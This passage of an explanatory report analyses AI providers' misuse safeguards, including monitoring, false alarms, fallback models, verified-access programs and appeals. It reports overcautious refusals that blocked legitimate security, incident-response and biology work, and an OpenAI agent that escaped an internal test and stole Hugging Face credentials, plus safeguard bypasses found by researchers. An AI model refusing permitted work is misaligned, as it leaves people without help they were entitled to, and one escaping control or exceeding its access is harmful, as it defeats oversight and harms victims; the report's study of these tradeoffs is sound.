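Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company considers this inadequate. The most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so a system has to compare activity over time to find it. Stolen login details are also hard to detect without a record of how an account is normally used. For these reasons, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with the release of Claude Fable 5. According to an Anthropic support page, the policy took effect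 on June 9, 2026, and changed the terms only for organizations with zero data retention.

Many of those organizations could not easily accept it. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see confidential information, and those rules usually exclude reviewers at AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic therefore announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer. OpenAI had introduced a similar storage policy the month before, according to The Stack.

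Anthropic opened the system as a public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers. The customer's security team can retrieve the alert and investigate it using the records in its own storage.

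This helps identify false alarms because it adds information that the earlier stages lacked. A bank's security team, for example, can find out whether an employee had permission to test a payment system, which neither a probe nor a reviewer at Anthropic could determine from the conversation.

Customers also now have to staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. A large bank probably has staff to review the alerts, but a small company may let them pile up. Anthropic has not published how many alerts a typical customer should expect or what share are false.

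The arrangement also makes it harder for Anthropic to measure its errors. Its staff cannot read a sample of the flagged conversations to estimate precision, so they would have to rely on what customers choose to report. And if the organization itself is carrying out the attack, the alert may go to the attackers.

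## What happens to flagged users and what false alarms cost them

The harm a false alarm does depends largely on how the company responds to the flag. A user may never notice a mistaken log entry, but a mistaken suspension can take away a tool they need for work every day. The table lists six possible responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged person loses | Does the company tell them? |
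|---|---|---|
| Logging the flag | Some privacy, and a clean record if flags count toward a later review | Often not |
| Warning | A few moments, and perhaps the willingness to ask again | Yes |
| Answer from a weaker model | Some quality, or a task the stronger model would have completed | Yes, on Claude Fable 5 |
| Stopped response | The answer, and sometimes the rest of a long task | They see the stop, but not always the reason |
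| Account review | Some capabilities, if stricter blocking follows | Not always |
| Suspension or ban | The whole service and any work that depends on it | They find out when they lose access, if not before |

The order is only a rough guide, because one stopped answer during a cyberattack may do more harm than a week's suspension of an account its owner rarely uses.

### Logs, warnings and hidden restrictions

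Logging a flag doesn't change the answer, so a single false flag has no immediate effect on the user. Many false flags can do the user considerable harm, because companies use them to judge accounts. OpenAI does not mention telling users when it starts to monitor their accounts more closely. A penetration tester could collect flags for months and learn of them only when the blocking became stricter.

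Logs also help companies correct mistakes. Anthropic retains Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, and records each time a person reads any of it.

A warning informs the user, but it can feel like an accusation. Anthropic's usage policy, in force since November 12, 2026, allows people to do security research on systems they own or operate. According to Cornelißen's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the policy also makes clear that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. A student who doesn't know this may stop asking, and the company will have no record of the loss.

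Companies have a reason to hide flags from users, because a visible flag gives an attacker information. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with hidden safeguards against its use in developing frontier AI systems. After a backlash, Anthropic made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." These safeguards address a different concern from cyberattacks and weapons, and Anthropic did not say in its statements whether a probe triggered them.

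In a statement posted on Hacker News, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. An attacker who sees every flag can keep changing a request until it passes. To stop that attacker, the company has to flag requests that look less suspicious, and more of those come from honest users. Those users at least know they were flagged, whereas a researcher under a hidden restriction could mistake a degraded answer for the best the model can do.

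### Answers from a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both offer flagged users a weaker model. Fable 5 switches automatically, while GPT-5.6 leaves the choice to the user.

When Claude Opus 4.8 takes over a request from Fable 5, the user sees a notice. Fable 5 can refuse instead, depending on its settings, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the launch. Anthropic considers an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than a refusal. Automatic switching suits an agent working unattended because the task can continue. But someone who reads only the finished result may miss the notice and not realize that a weaker model did part of the work.

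When GPT-5.6 blocks a response in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can retry the prompt on a less capable model or rephrase it. The user always knows which model is responding, but someone has to be present to choose. OpenAI mentions the retry option only for these two products, so a business that builds its own service on GPT-5.6 may have to provide its own fallback.

An attacker can also get the weaker model's answer under either arrangement, so the company relies on that model being less dangerous or having adequate safeguards of its own.

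For some requests, switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 takes little help away from either defenders or attackers. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration.

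Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. By then the US government had responded to the report with export controls, and Anthropic had suspended the model for all users. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not report how many more.

Some independent tests measured how much a fallback model lowers success rates. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. When the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. If both groups of tasks were equally hard, the fallback lost about 5 successes per 100 diverted tasks, while stopping those tasks outright would have lost about 23.

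Opus 4.8 alone passed only 15.8% of the full test, so the diverted tasks may have been slightly easier than the rest, or Fable 5 may have completed part of the work before the switch. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

Refusals had a much larger effect. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped roughly 40% of the questions. At launch, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so the classifiers were largely working as intended, even though few people would call these exam questions dangerous.

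That result is compatible with Anthropic's report that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Most people rarely ask about biology or chemistry, so the overall rate could be low even if fallbacks are common among those who do. A student who asks about little else while revising for a science exam could lose the stronger model for much of the evening.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology they were studying. Before the update, patients and students had been getting a weaker model's answers to many questions that Anthropic later decided Fable 5 could safely answer. Anthropic did not report how many people this affected.

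### Stopped responses and restricted accounts

OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but the increase may include many more false alarms. OpenAI plans to reduce the "friction for benign users" as it learns from real use.

If traffic stayed the same, the new safeguards could stop ten times as many real attacks only if the old ones had missed at least 90% of them. Suppose the old safeguards stopped 100 requests, of which 5 were real attacks, and missed another 5 attacks. New safeguards that stopped 1,000 requests could catch at most 10 attacks, so at least 990 of the stops would be false alarms, up from 95.

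The real increase in false alarms could be smaller. The old safeguards may have missed far more than half of all attacks, and a more capable model may attract more attackers. OpenAI may also have widened its definition of potentially harmful activity, in which case some of the newly blocked requests would be work it now intends to block.

Restrictions on an account last longer than a stopped answer. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and recognizes that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Putting a flagged account under stricter blocking can create a cycle, because the same work then produces more flags. The penetration testers in the earlier example averaged 10 false flags each. If stricter settings tripled that number, their accounts would look more suspicious even though their work hadn't changed.

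A suspension cuts off all of a user's access at once. An employee of a large company may be able to use a colleague's account or ask the company's contact at the provider for help. A freelancer or independent researcher often has neither option, so a mistaken suspension probably harms them more. They are also likely to have more trouble getting an exemption in advance, since some exemption programs accept only organizations.

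Users of Fable 5 can report false alarms to Anthropic by running a feedback command in Claude Code, clicking thumbs-down on the fallback, or filing an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic uses these reports to tune its classifiers, which may help later users more than the person whose work was stopped.

### The developer and the incident responders

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 19, 2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own project. It found a problem that he could fix with a one-line change, but the safeguards then stopped the work.

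He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several business days, showing identification and giving up any exemption from data retention. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With a copy hosted in the EU, he confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked that the fix worked.

techtipsy does not name the Claude model or the safeguard. Anthropic runs a probe on all traffic to Fable 5.1, but the developer may have been using another model. A probe, a text classifier or the model's own training could have caused the stop.

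It is also unclear whether the stop was a mistake under Anthropic's rules. Cornelißen notes that ordinary code review and repairs to known flaws are supposed to work without an exemption. But confirming a flaw can mean trying to exploit it, which Anthropic's exemption program covers. The developer had run into the problem before, when he wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his own services. He complains that Claude directed him to an older model, which also resisted.

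The post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, so many readers found it interesting, but the score doesn't measure how many had the same experience.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems and stole credentials. To reconstruct the attack, the security team needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code.

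The team switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model in the same series, and ran it on the company's own computers, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. With AI analysis, the team finished in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* and Antipov's *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (2026) both identify them as Claude Opus and Fable. None of these accounts establishes whether a probe was involved.

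The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI agent that had escaped from an internal test. Antipov reports that OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers to measure what the agent could do. The defenders therefore faced restrictions that the agent did not.

An attacker could have submitted the same log, so even a better classifier could not have determined with certainty from the text alone whether the user was malicious. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She advised security teams to keep a tested model of their own as a backup.

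In August, *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, used the Hugging Face incident as its main example. It argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work while an attack continues, but it adds no second case. It also states that the refusal delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face gives no estimate of the time lost and writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

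### Measured and estimated costs

The two cases show that safeguards sometimes stop legitimate security work, but not how often. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse requests but gives no rates itself. Antipov mentions a study in which models refused legitimate defensive requests noticeably more often when the requests contained sensitive terms, but gives no figures.

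OpenAI measured how often its models needlessly refused benign biology requests with the outer safeguards removed. GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of them, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. The share of severe requests that the model handled safely fell slightly, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol. OpenAI was therefore making the model itself more willing to help with biology while adding activation classifiers that could stop its answers. The 1% leaves out any answers that the classifiers stopped, so it doesn't measure how often biologists are blocked in practice.

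Anthropic's latest figure is also incomplete, because it is a percentage and doesn't show how many people the safeguards still affect. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks in those tests had added no protection.

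None of these figures measures the time users lose to false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, a company with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly stop about 500 exchanges in a million. If each stop delayed the user by ten minutes, users would lose about 83 hours a day at a million daily exchanges, and about 8,300 hours a day at 100 million.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the lost time may be distributed. If 490 of the 500 people lose two minutes each and the other ten each lose an eight-hour working day, the total is about 96 hours, and those ten people account for 83% of it. A company that surveyed a small sample of flagged users could easily miss all ten and conclude that false alarms do very little harm.

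False stops can also prevent security work from getting done, a loss that counting only the user's time leaves out. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute interruption costs $10. If 1 in 10,000 false stops also leaves a flaw unrepaired, and an attacker later uses it to do $100,000 of damage, the average cost of a false stop rises by another $10. Such losses fall partly on the flagged person's customers, who may never learn that a safeguard contributed.

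A company could replace some of these guesses with measurements. It can see in its logs whether a stopped user rephrases the request, finishes the task on a weaker model or leaves. It would have to ask users who left whether they solved the problem elsewhere. It would also need to survey students and independent users separately, since a survey of business customers would miss them.

### Users who move to other models

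techtipsy argues that safeguards burden honest people while criminals simply use models without them. Cisco Talos makes the same point, adding that state-sponsored hackers moved to models they ran themselves after providers banned them. Cornelißen cites the FBI for the claim that attackers prefer models without such safeguards.

Capable alternatives to Claude exist. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attack code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a competitor is unsafe,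 but this finding also helps Anthropic's critics, because it means that an attacker blocked by Claude can use another model.

The effect of such alternatives on the value of a safeguard depends on d, the share of blocked attackers who get equally good help elsewhere:

false stops per harmful request prevented = false stops per harmful request blocked / (1 − d)

Suppose a company wrongly stops 1,000 honest requests for each harmful one it blocks, and each false stop costs a user $10 of time. If no attacker can get the same help elsewhere, keeping an attacker from getting help with one request costs users $10,000. If 90% of attackers can get it elsewhere, the cost is $100,000. As that share approaches 100%, the cost grows without limit, because the safeguard interrupts the same number of honest users but keeps almost no attackers from getting help.

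The main reply is that a severe attack would do far more damage than all these interruptions. In the earlier biological weapons example, where each missed request had an expected cost of $100,000, blocking would remain worthwhile until about 90% of attackers could get equally good help elsewhere. For a minor kind of cybercrime with an expected cost of $1,000 per request, blocking at this false alarm rate would not be worthwhile even if attackers had no alternative.

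The cases of displacement described here all concern cybersecurity. They don't show that someone seeking a biological weapon could get equally good help from an open-weight model, so a company could reasonably tolerate more false alarms in biology than in routine vulnerability research.

Attackers who switch may also get worse help or need more time. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and a biological attacker to need repeated advice, so frequent blocks can raise the effort required even if some requests get through. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6* that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so a classifier that discriminates well could favor defenders by letting people find and repair flaws while stopping them from combining the steps of an attack.

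Safeguards lose value when attackers get past them, just as they do when attackers leave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found widely applicable ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. The institute had far more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, and OpenAI worked to fix each problem the institute reported. Still, an honest developer is much less likely than an attacker to spend hours trying to get past a block.

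There is little evidence yet on how much harm unrestricted models cause. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in an October 6 article that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This could mean that most attackers are held back by something other than access to a capable model, which would weaken both the case for blocking and the fear that it drives attackers to unrestricted models. But investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and trace a major attack.

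Moving to another model can also help honest users, as it did when Hugging Face kept its credentials on its own computers. But running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and specialist staff, and Cisco Talos warns that obtaining the processors can take months. Talos suggests a cheaper system that detects refusals and automatically sends the same prompts to a smaller, unrestricted model. This would restore legitimate work quickly, but it would also answer a malicious employee whose request the first provider had rightly refused.

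If the provider switches flagged users to a weaker model on the same service, they have less reason to leave, and the provider can still watch for later signs of misuse. This helps less if the weaker model also refuses, as techtipsy complains it did.

A company's false-alarm figures can look better because frustrated users have left. In the earlier example based on the Iris probe's results, 10,000 benign sessions produced 53 false flags on ordinary coding and 48 on security work. If half of the security users left, false flags on security work would fall to 24, and the total would fall from 101 to 77. The company would record about a quarter fewer false alarms without improving its probe, and would have lost many of the users it most needed to stop interrupting.

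## Verified access and different thresholds for different users

A company may lose fewer security users if it verifies their identities. If people who pass an identity check misuse the model less often than others who send the same text, the company can require a higher probe score before it flags them.

### How identity changes the threshold

The base-rate correction adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the probe's logit. Dividing the prior odds by ten lowers the sum by ln 10, or about 2.3, so the probe's logit must be about 2.3 higher to imply the same probability of misuse.

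Suppose a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 false flags, and 1 in 100,000 exchanges from unverified users is harmful. A well-calibrated probe trained on balanced data should then flag exchanges with logits above 2.3 (a score of 0.91). If only 1 in a million exchanges from verified users is harmful, the threshold for those users should be 4.6 (a score of 0.99).

Suppose that logits follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 3, centered on −4.5 for benign exchanges and 4.5 for harmful ones. Raising the threshold from 2.3 to 4.6 cuts the false-positive rate from 1.17% to 0.12% and recall from 77% to 49%. In 10 million exchanges from verified users, 10 of them attacks, the company would wrongly flag about 105,000 fewer exchanges and miss about 3 more attacks. The change is worthwhile because it avoids about 37,000 false flags for each extra miss. Attacks are ten times as common among unverified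 users, so the same change would avoid only about 3,700 false flags per extra miss, too few to justify it.

The 2.3 figure is based on the assumption that a given score is equally strong evidence of misuse in both groups. But security professionals' harmless work tends to score higher than other people's, so a high score from one of them is weaker evidence. The company therefore has reason to raise their threshold further.

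Knowing who sent a request helps most when its text doesn't show whether the sender has permission. In an earlier example, 10 attackers and 990 professionals sent the same request, and the company could flag all of them or none. Suppose 900 of the professionals and one of the attackers have passed verification.

| Senders of the same text | Professionals | Attackers | Chance that a request is misuse |
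|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 900 | 1 | 1 in 901 |
| Unverified | 90 | 9 | 1 in 11 |

By flagging only the unverified senders, the company stops nine of the ten attackers and interrupts 90 professionals instead of 990.

However, the 90 unverified professionals may end up worse off. Before verification, the chance that a request was misuse was 1 in 100 for all users. It is now 1 in 11 for unverified users, because each honest person who verifies makes misuse a larger share of the remaining unverified traffic. The odds have risen about tenfold, so a company that set its thresholds by these odds would lower the one for unverified users by about 2.3 logits.

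Companies also tighten safeguards for users they distrust. GPT-6 Astra is stricter about refusing requests from high-risk accounts, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes to training. This changes the model's own behavior rather than a probe's threshold, but the reasoning is the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much less often verified users misuse their models, so the tenfold difference is only an illustration.

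### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers in early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
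| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own testing team must document the company's security program, show the team's experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged vulnerability. A small firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted work document. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access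 applications together with the US government.

Approval relaxes the cyber safeguards on Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The list of covered models does not include Fable. Approval does not affect the biology safeguards. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake. In an email to one approved member, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting mistaken blocks so that its staff could review them.

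Approval covers an organization's work on its own systems. A firm that uses Claude to test a client's systems needs a second approval, which has a target turnaround of about a week.

These checks are better at confirming who someone is than whether they have permission for a particular job. Anthropic asks for confirmation that a company authorizes its tests, but it does not describe checking with the target's owner that each test is authorized. A verified tester attacking a company that hasn't given permission could send exactly the same text as one doing authorized work. Verification makes such an attack less likely but does not rule it out.

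### OpenAI's Daybreak and the 95% figure

OpenAI's cyber access program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red is for authorized security assessments and vulnerability research. The table shows how OpenAI described access at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
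| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, except in organizations that also have Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

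Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who passes every check still gets standard safeguards on the newest models.

OpenAI asks organizations about their cybersecurity capabilities, the work they plan to do and the accounts they will use. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a hardware security key. OpenAI gives no target time for a decision, and its support staff cannot override a refusal.

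OpenAI introduced the two tiers in August 2026, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). According to the announcement, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the same figures, along with two intermediate results.

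| Model and access | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The 1.5% and 95% completion rates therefore come from two different models. According to OpenAI's announcement, Blue removes the system-level safeguards from Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the rest of the increase came from using a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. Relaxing a probe's threshold does little to help a penetration tester if the model itself still refuses the request.

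Sol itself refused about 98% of these requests, leaving the outer safeguards almost nothing to stop, so the test is not evidence that those safeguards rarely block legitimate work. They could have a much larger effect on routine defensive work, which Sol does not refuse. The test is also OpenAI's own, and it measures whether a model responds without establishing that the requests came from people with permission.

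In one published example, a user asked for a tool that gets past a computer's password protections and decrypts a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three configurations refused. The request did not mention a client, a contract or a test machine, and a thief could have sent the same request, so decisions in such cases have to depend on who the user is.

OpenAI now describes Blue more cautiously. In its current help pages, it promises "more precise safeguards" and warns that the system may still block, slow or reroute an approved user's request. It does not explain there whether it raises a probe's threshold for these users, sends their flags to a different check, or switches some classifiers off.

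### Access for biologists

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a program open only to vetted organizations. An applicant must prove its identity, the authority of the person applying, and a research purpose that fits its mission. It must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. If it suspects misuse or unauthorized access, it must notify OpenAI within 24 hours.

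Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and data analysis. They also include "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a virology student could get access through a university but not as an individual. Organizations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for institutions with service agreements, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Neither OpenAI page gives a waiting time.

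Anthropic's usage policy names a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the cyber program. In a call for rare-disease research projects, Anthropic wrote that work likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for an exemption.

### Who remains outside

OpenAI does not approve anyone under 18 for Daybreak, and neither company's cyber program is open to people on free plans. These rules exclude many students learning security, including some who need to practice the attacks they will later defend against.

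Independent professionals can get only part of the access that a company can. Anthropic's Defense Access covers bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, but authorized penetration testing belongs to a tier closed to individuals, so a freelance tester would have to apply as a business. A one-person firm without an accreditation or a credited vulnerability would still be ineligible, however good its work, because it would need two certified testers.

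Access can also depend on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment among the possible reasons for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These may be reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an honest researcher cannot remove them by supplying better evidence, so a country's average risk counts against everyone who works there.

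OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. These groups must still pass the checks to benefit from the subsidy.

Even well-qualified people can fail verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company reports passing the identity check but still being refused. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, but OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

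### What verification costs in privacy and delay

Applicants give up some privacy before they get any help. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that the company Persona handles Anthropic's identity checks and that Anthropic does not train its models on the identity data. It also reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that fail the checks, which gives an honest person with unusual documents a reason not to apply.

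Members still give up privacy after approval, because Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data. Cornelißen notes that this is especially awkward for security work, where conversations may describe unfixed flaws in a company's own product. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, but individuals are unlikely to have one.

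Applying for verified access is more worthwhile the more often the safeguards wrongly stop a user. Suppose applying takes three hours and each false stop wastes ten minutes. A penetration tester who sends 10,000 requests a year, 1% of which are wrongly stopped, loses about 17 hours, so applying saves time overall within a few months. A developer who sends as many requests but has only 0.05% wrongly stopped loses 50 minutes a year and would do better to put up with the interruptions. Verification therefore suits specialists, while occasional users still depend on the accuracy of the ordinary safeguards.

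A two-day wait for approval is short for someone planning a month of tests but too long for someone responding to a break-in. Incident responders need to get approval in advance and test their access, because approval alone often doesn't activate it. On many Anthropic plans, an administrator must first assign the access, and OpenAI's version stays off until someone enables it for the request.

### Stolen accounts and false claims

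An account with relaxed safeguards is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that verification measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

A few stolen accounts could remove the reason for a separate threshold. Suppose thieves control 1 in 1,000 verified accounts, each stolen account sends as many requests as other accounts do, and 1 in 100 of the thieves' requests is harmful. Stolen accounts would then add 1 harmful exchange per 100,000 to the verified traffic. This alone equals the rate assumed above for unverified users, so verified users should no longer get a higher threshold.

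This is why so many of the requirements concern account security. With OpenAI's hardware keys, a stolen password is not enough to log in, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods for Defense Access, as it already does for the higher tiers. Those tiers also limit the number of users, which leaves a thief fewer accounts to target.

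Account security does not stop a verified person who turns malicious. The fired employee from the earlier example might keep a working login for an hour after leaving, and so would not need to steal a password. Other users may lie from the start. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes users who evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and concealed the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic noticed their behavior and cut them off. It does not know whether they wanted to make a weapon, so blocking them may have stopped legitimate research.

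The companies' main reply is that monitoring continues after verification. For a verified user, a company could keep the old threshold of 2.3 for recording a flag and use 4.6 for blocking. The user would get an answer to most requests that score between the two, and reviewers could still look for a pattern in the flags. Verification also gives the company the user's real name, which should deter some people from misusing their access.

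Monitoring works better against long attacks than against someone who needs a single answer, because a reviewer who reads the exchange later cannot take the answer back. Monitoring is also weaker when the company keeps no data. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated flags in its program, but organizations with a retention exemption can join without storing their conversations at Anthropic.

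### Appeals

Verification is meant to prevent mistaken interruptions, while appeals correct them afterward. A user might want to challenge an account suspension or a block, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of November 2026 distinguishes the two. Anthropic may suspend an account for a suspected violation, but "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation".

The words "by itself" allow Anthropic to treat blocks as evidence when it has other reasons for suspicion. The policy also prohibits deliberately bypassing the safeguards without permission. An honest tester who rewords a blocked request until it passes may look much like someone doing that, so the verification program is a safer option.

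For bans, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives the number of appeals. The table adds figures that Anthropic published for the previous half-year.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to admit them, or received stronger appeals. The figures cover bans of every kind, and Anthropic does not report how many bans involved cybersecurity or biology, or how many began with a probe.

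The number of mistaken bans is also unknown. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in the first half of 2026. If the other bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million, rather than the 42,000 found among appealed bans. The true number is probably between the two, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone who created a hundred fake accounts. But some innocent people give up, and they may do so because they have less need for the service or less time to argue.

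An appeal can bring in facts that the first decision lacked, such as a contract with a client. If the system stopped an answer, an appeal usually comes too late, because the user has already found another way to finish the task. Appeals are more useful after a ban, which lasts until someone reverses it.

### Withholding a model until its safeguards improve

A company can also decide that no threshold is good enough yet. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its safeguards and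 how developers test them.

For the public, withholding a new model has the same effect as setting the threshold so low that the probe flags every exchange. It prevents all legitimate use along with the misuse.

Waiting therefore does not immediately help people affected by false alarms. If Anthropic released the model with an overcautious filter, a biologist could still use it for whatever the filter allowed and use an older model for the rest. The reason to wait has to be the attacks that the present filters would miss. If 10 million people would each gain $5 a month from the new model, a two-month delay costs them $100 million. If each missed request has an expected cost of $100,000, as in the earlier biological weapons example, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1,000 such requests from succeeding. Requests that attackers could take to an equally capable competitor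 do not count toward that total.

Anthropic also released Fable 5 first and loosened its biology filters later. This gave most users the model sooner but disadvantaged people with ordinary biology questions.

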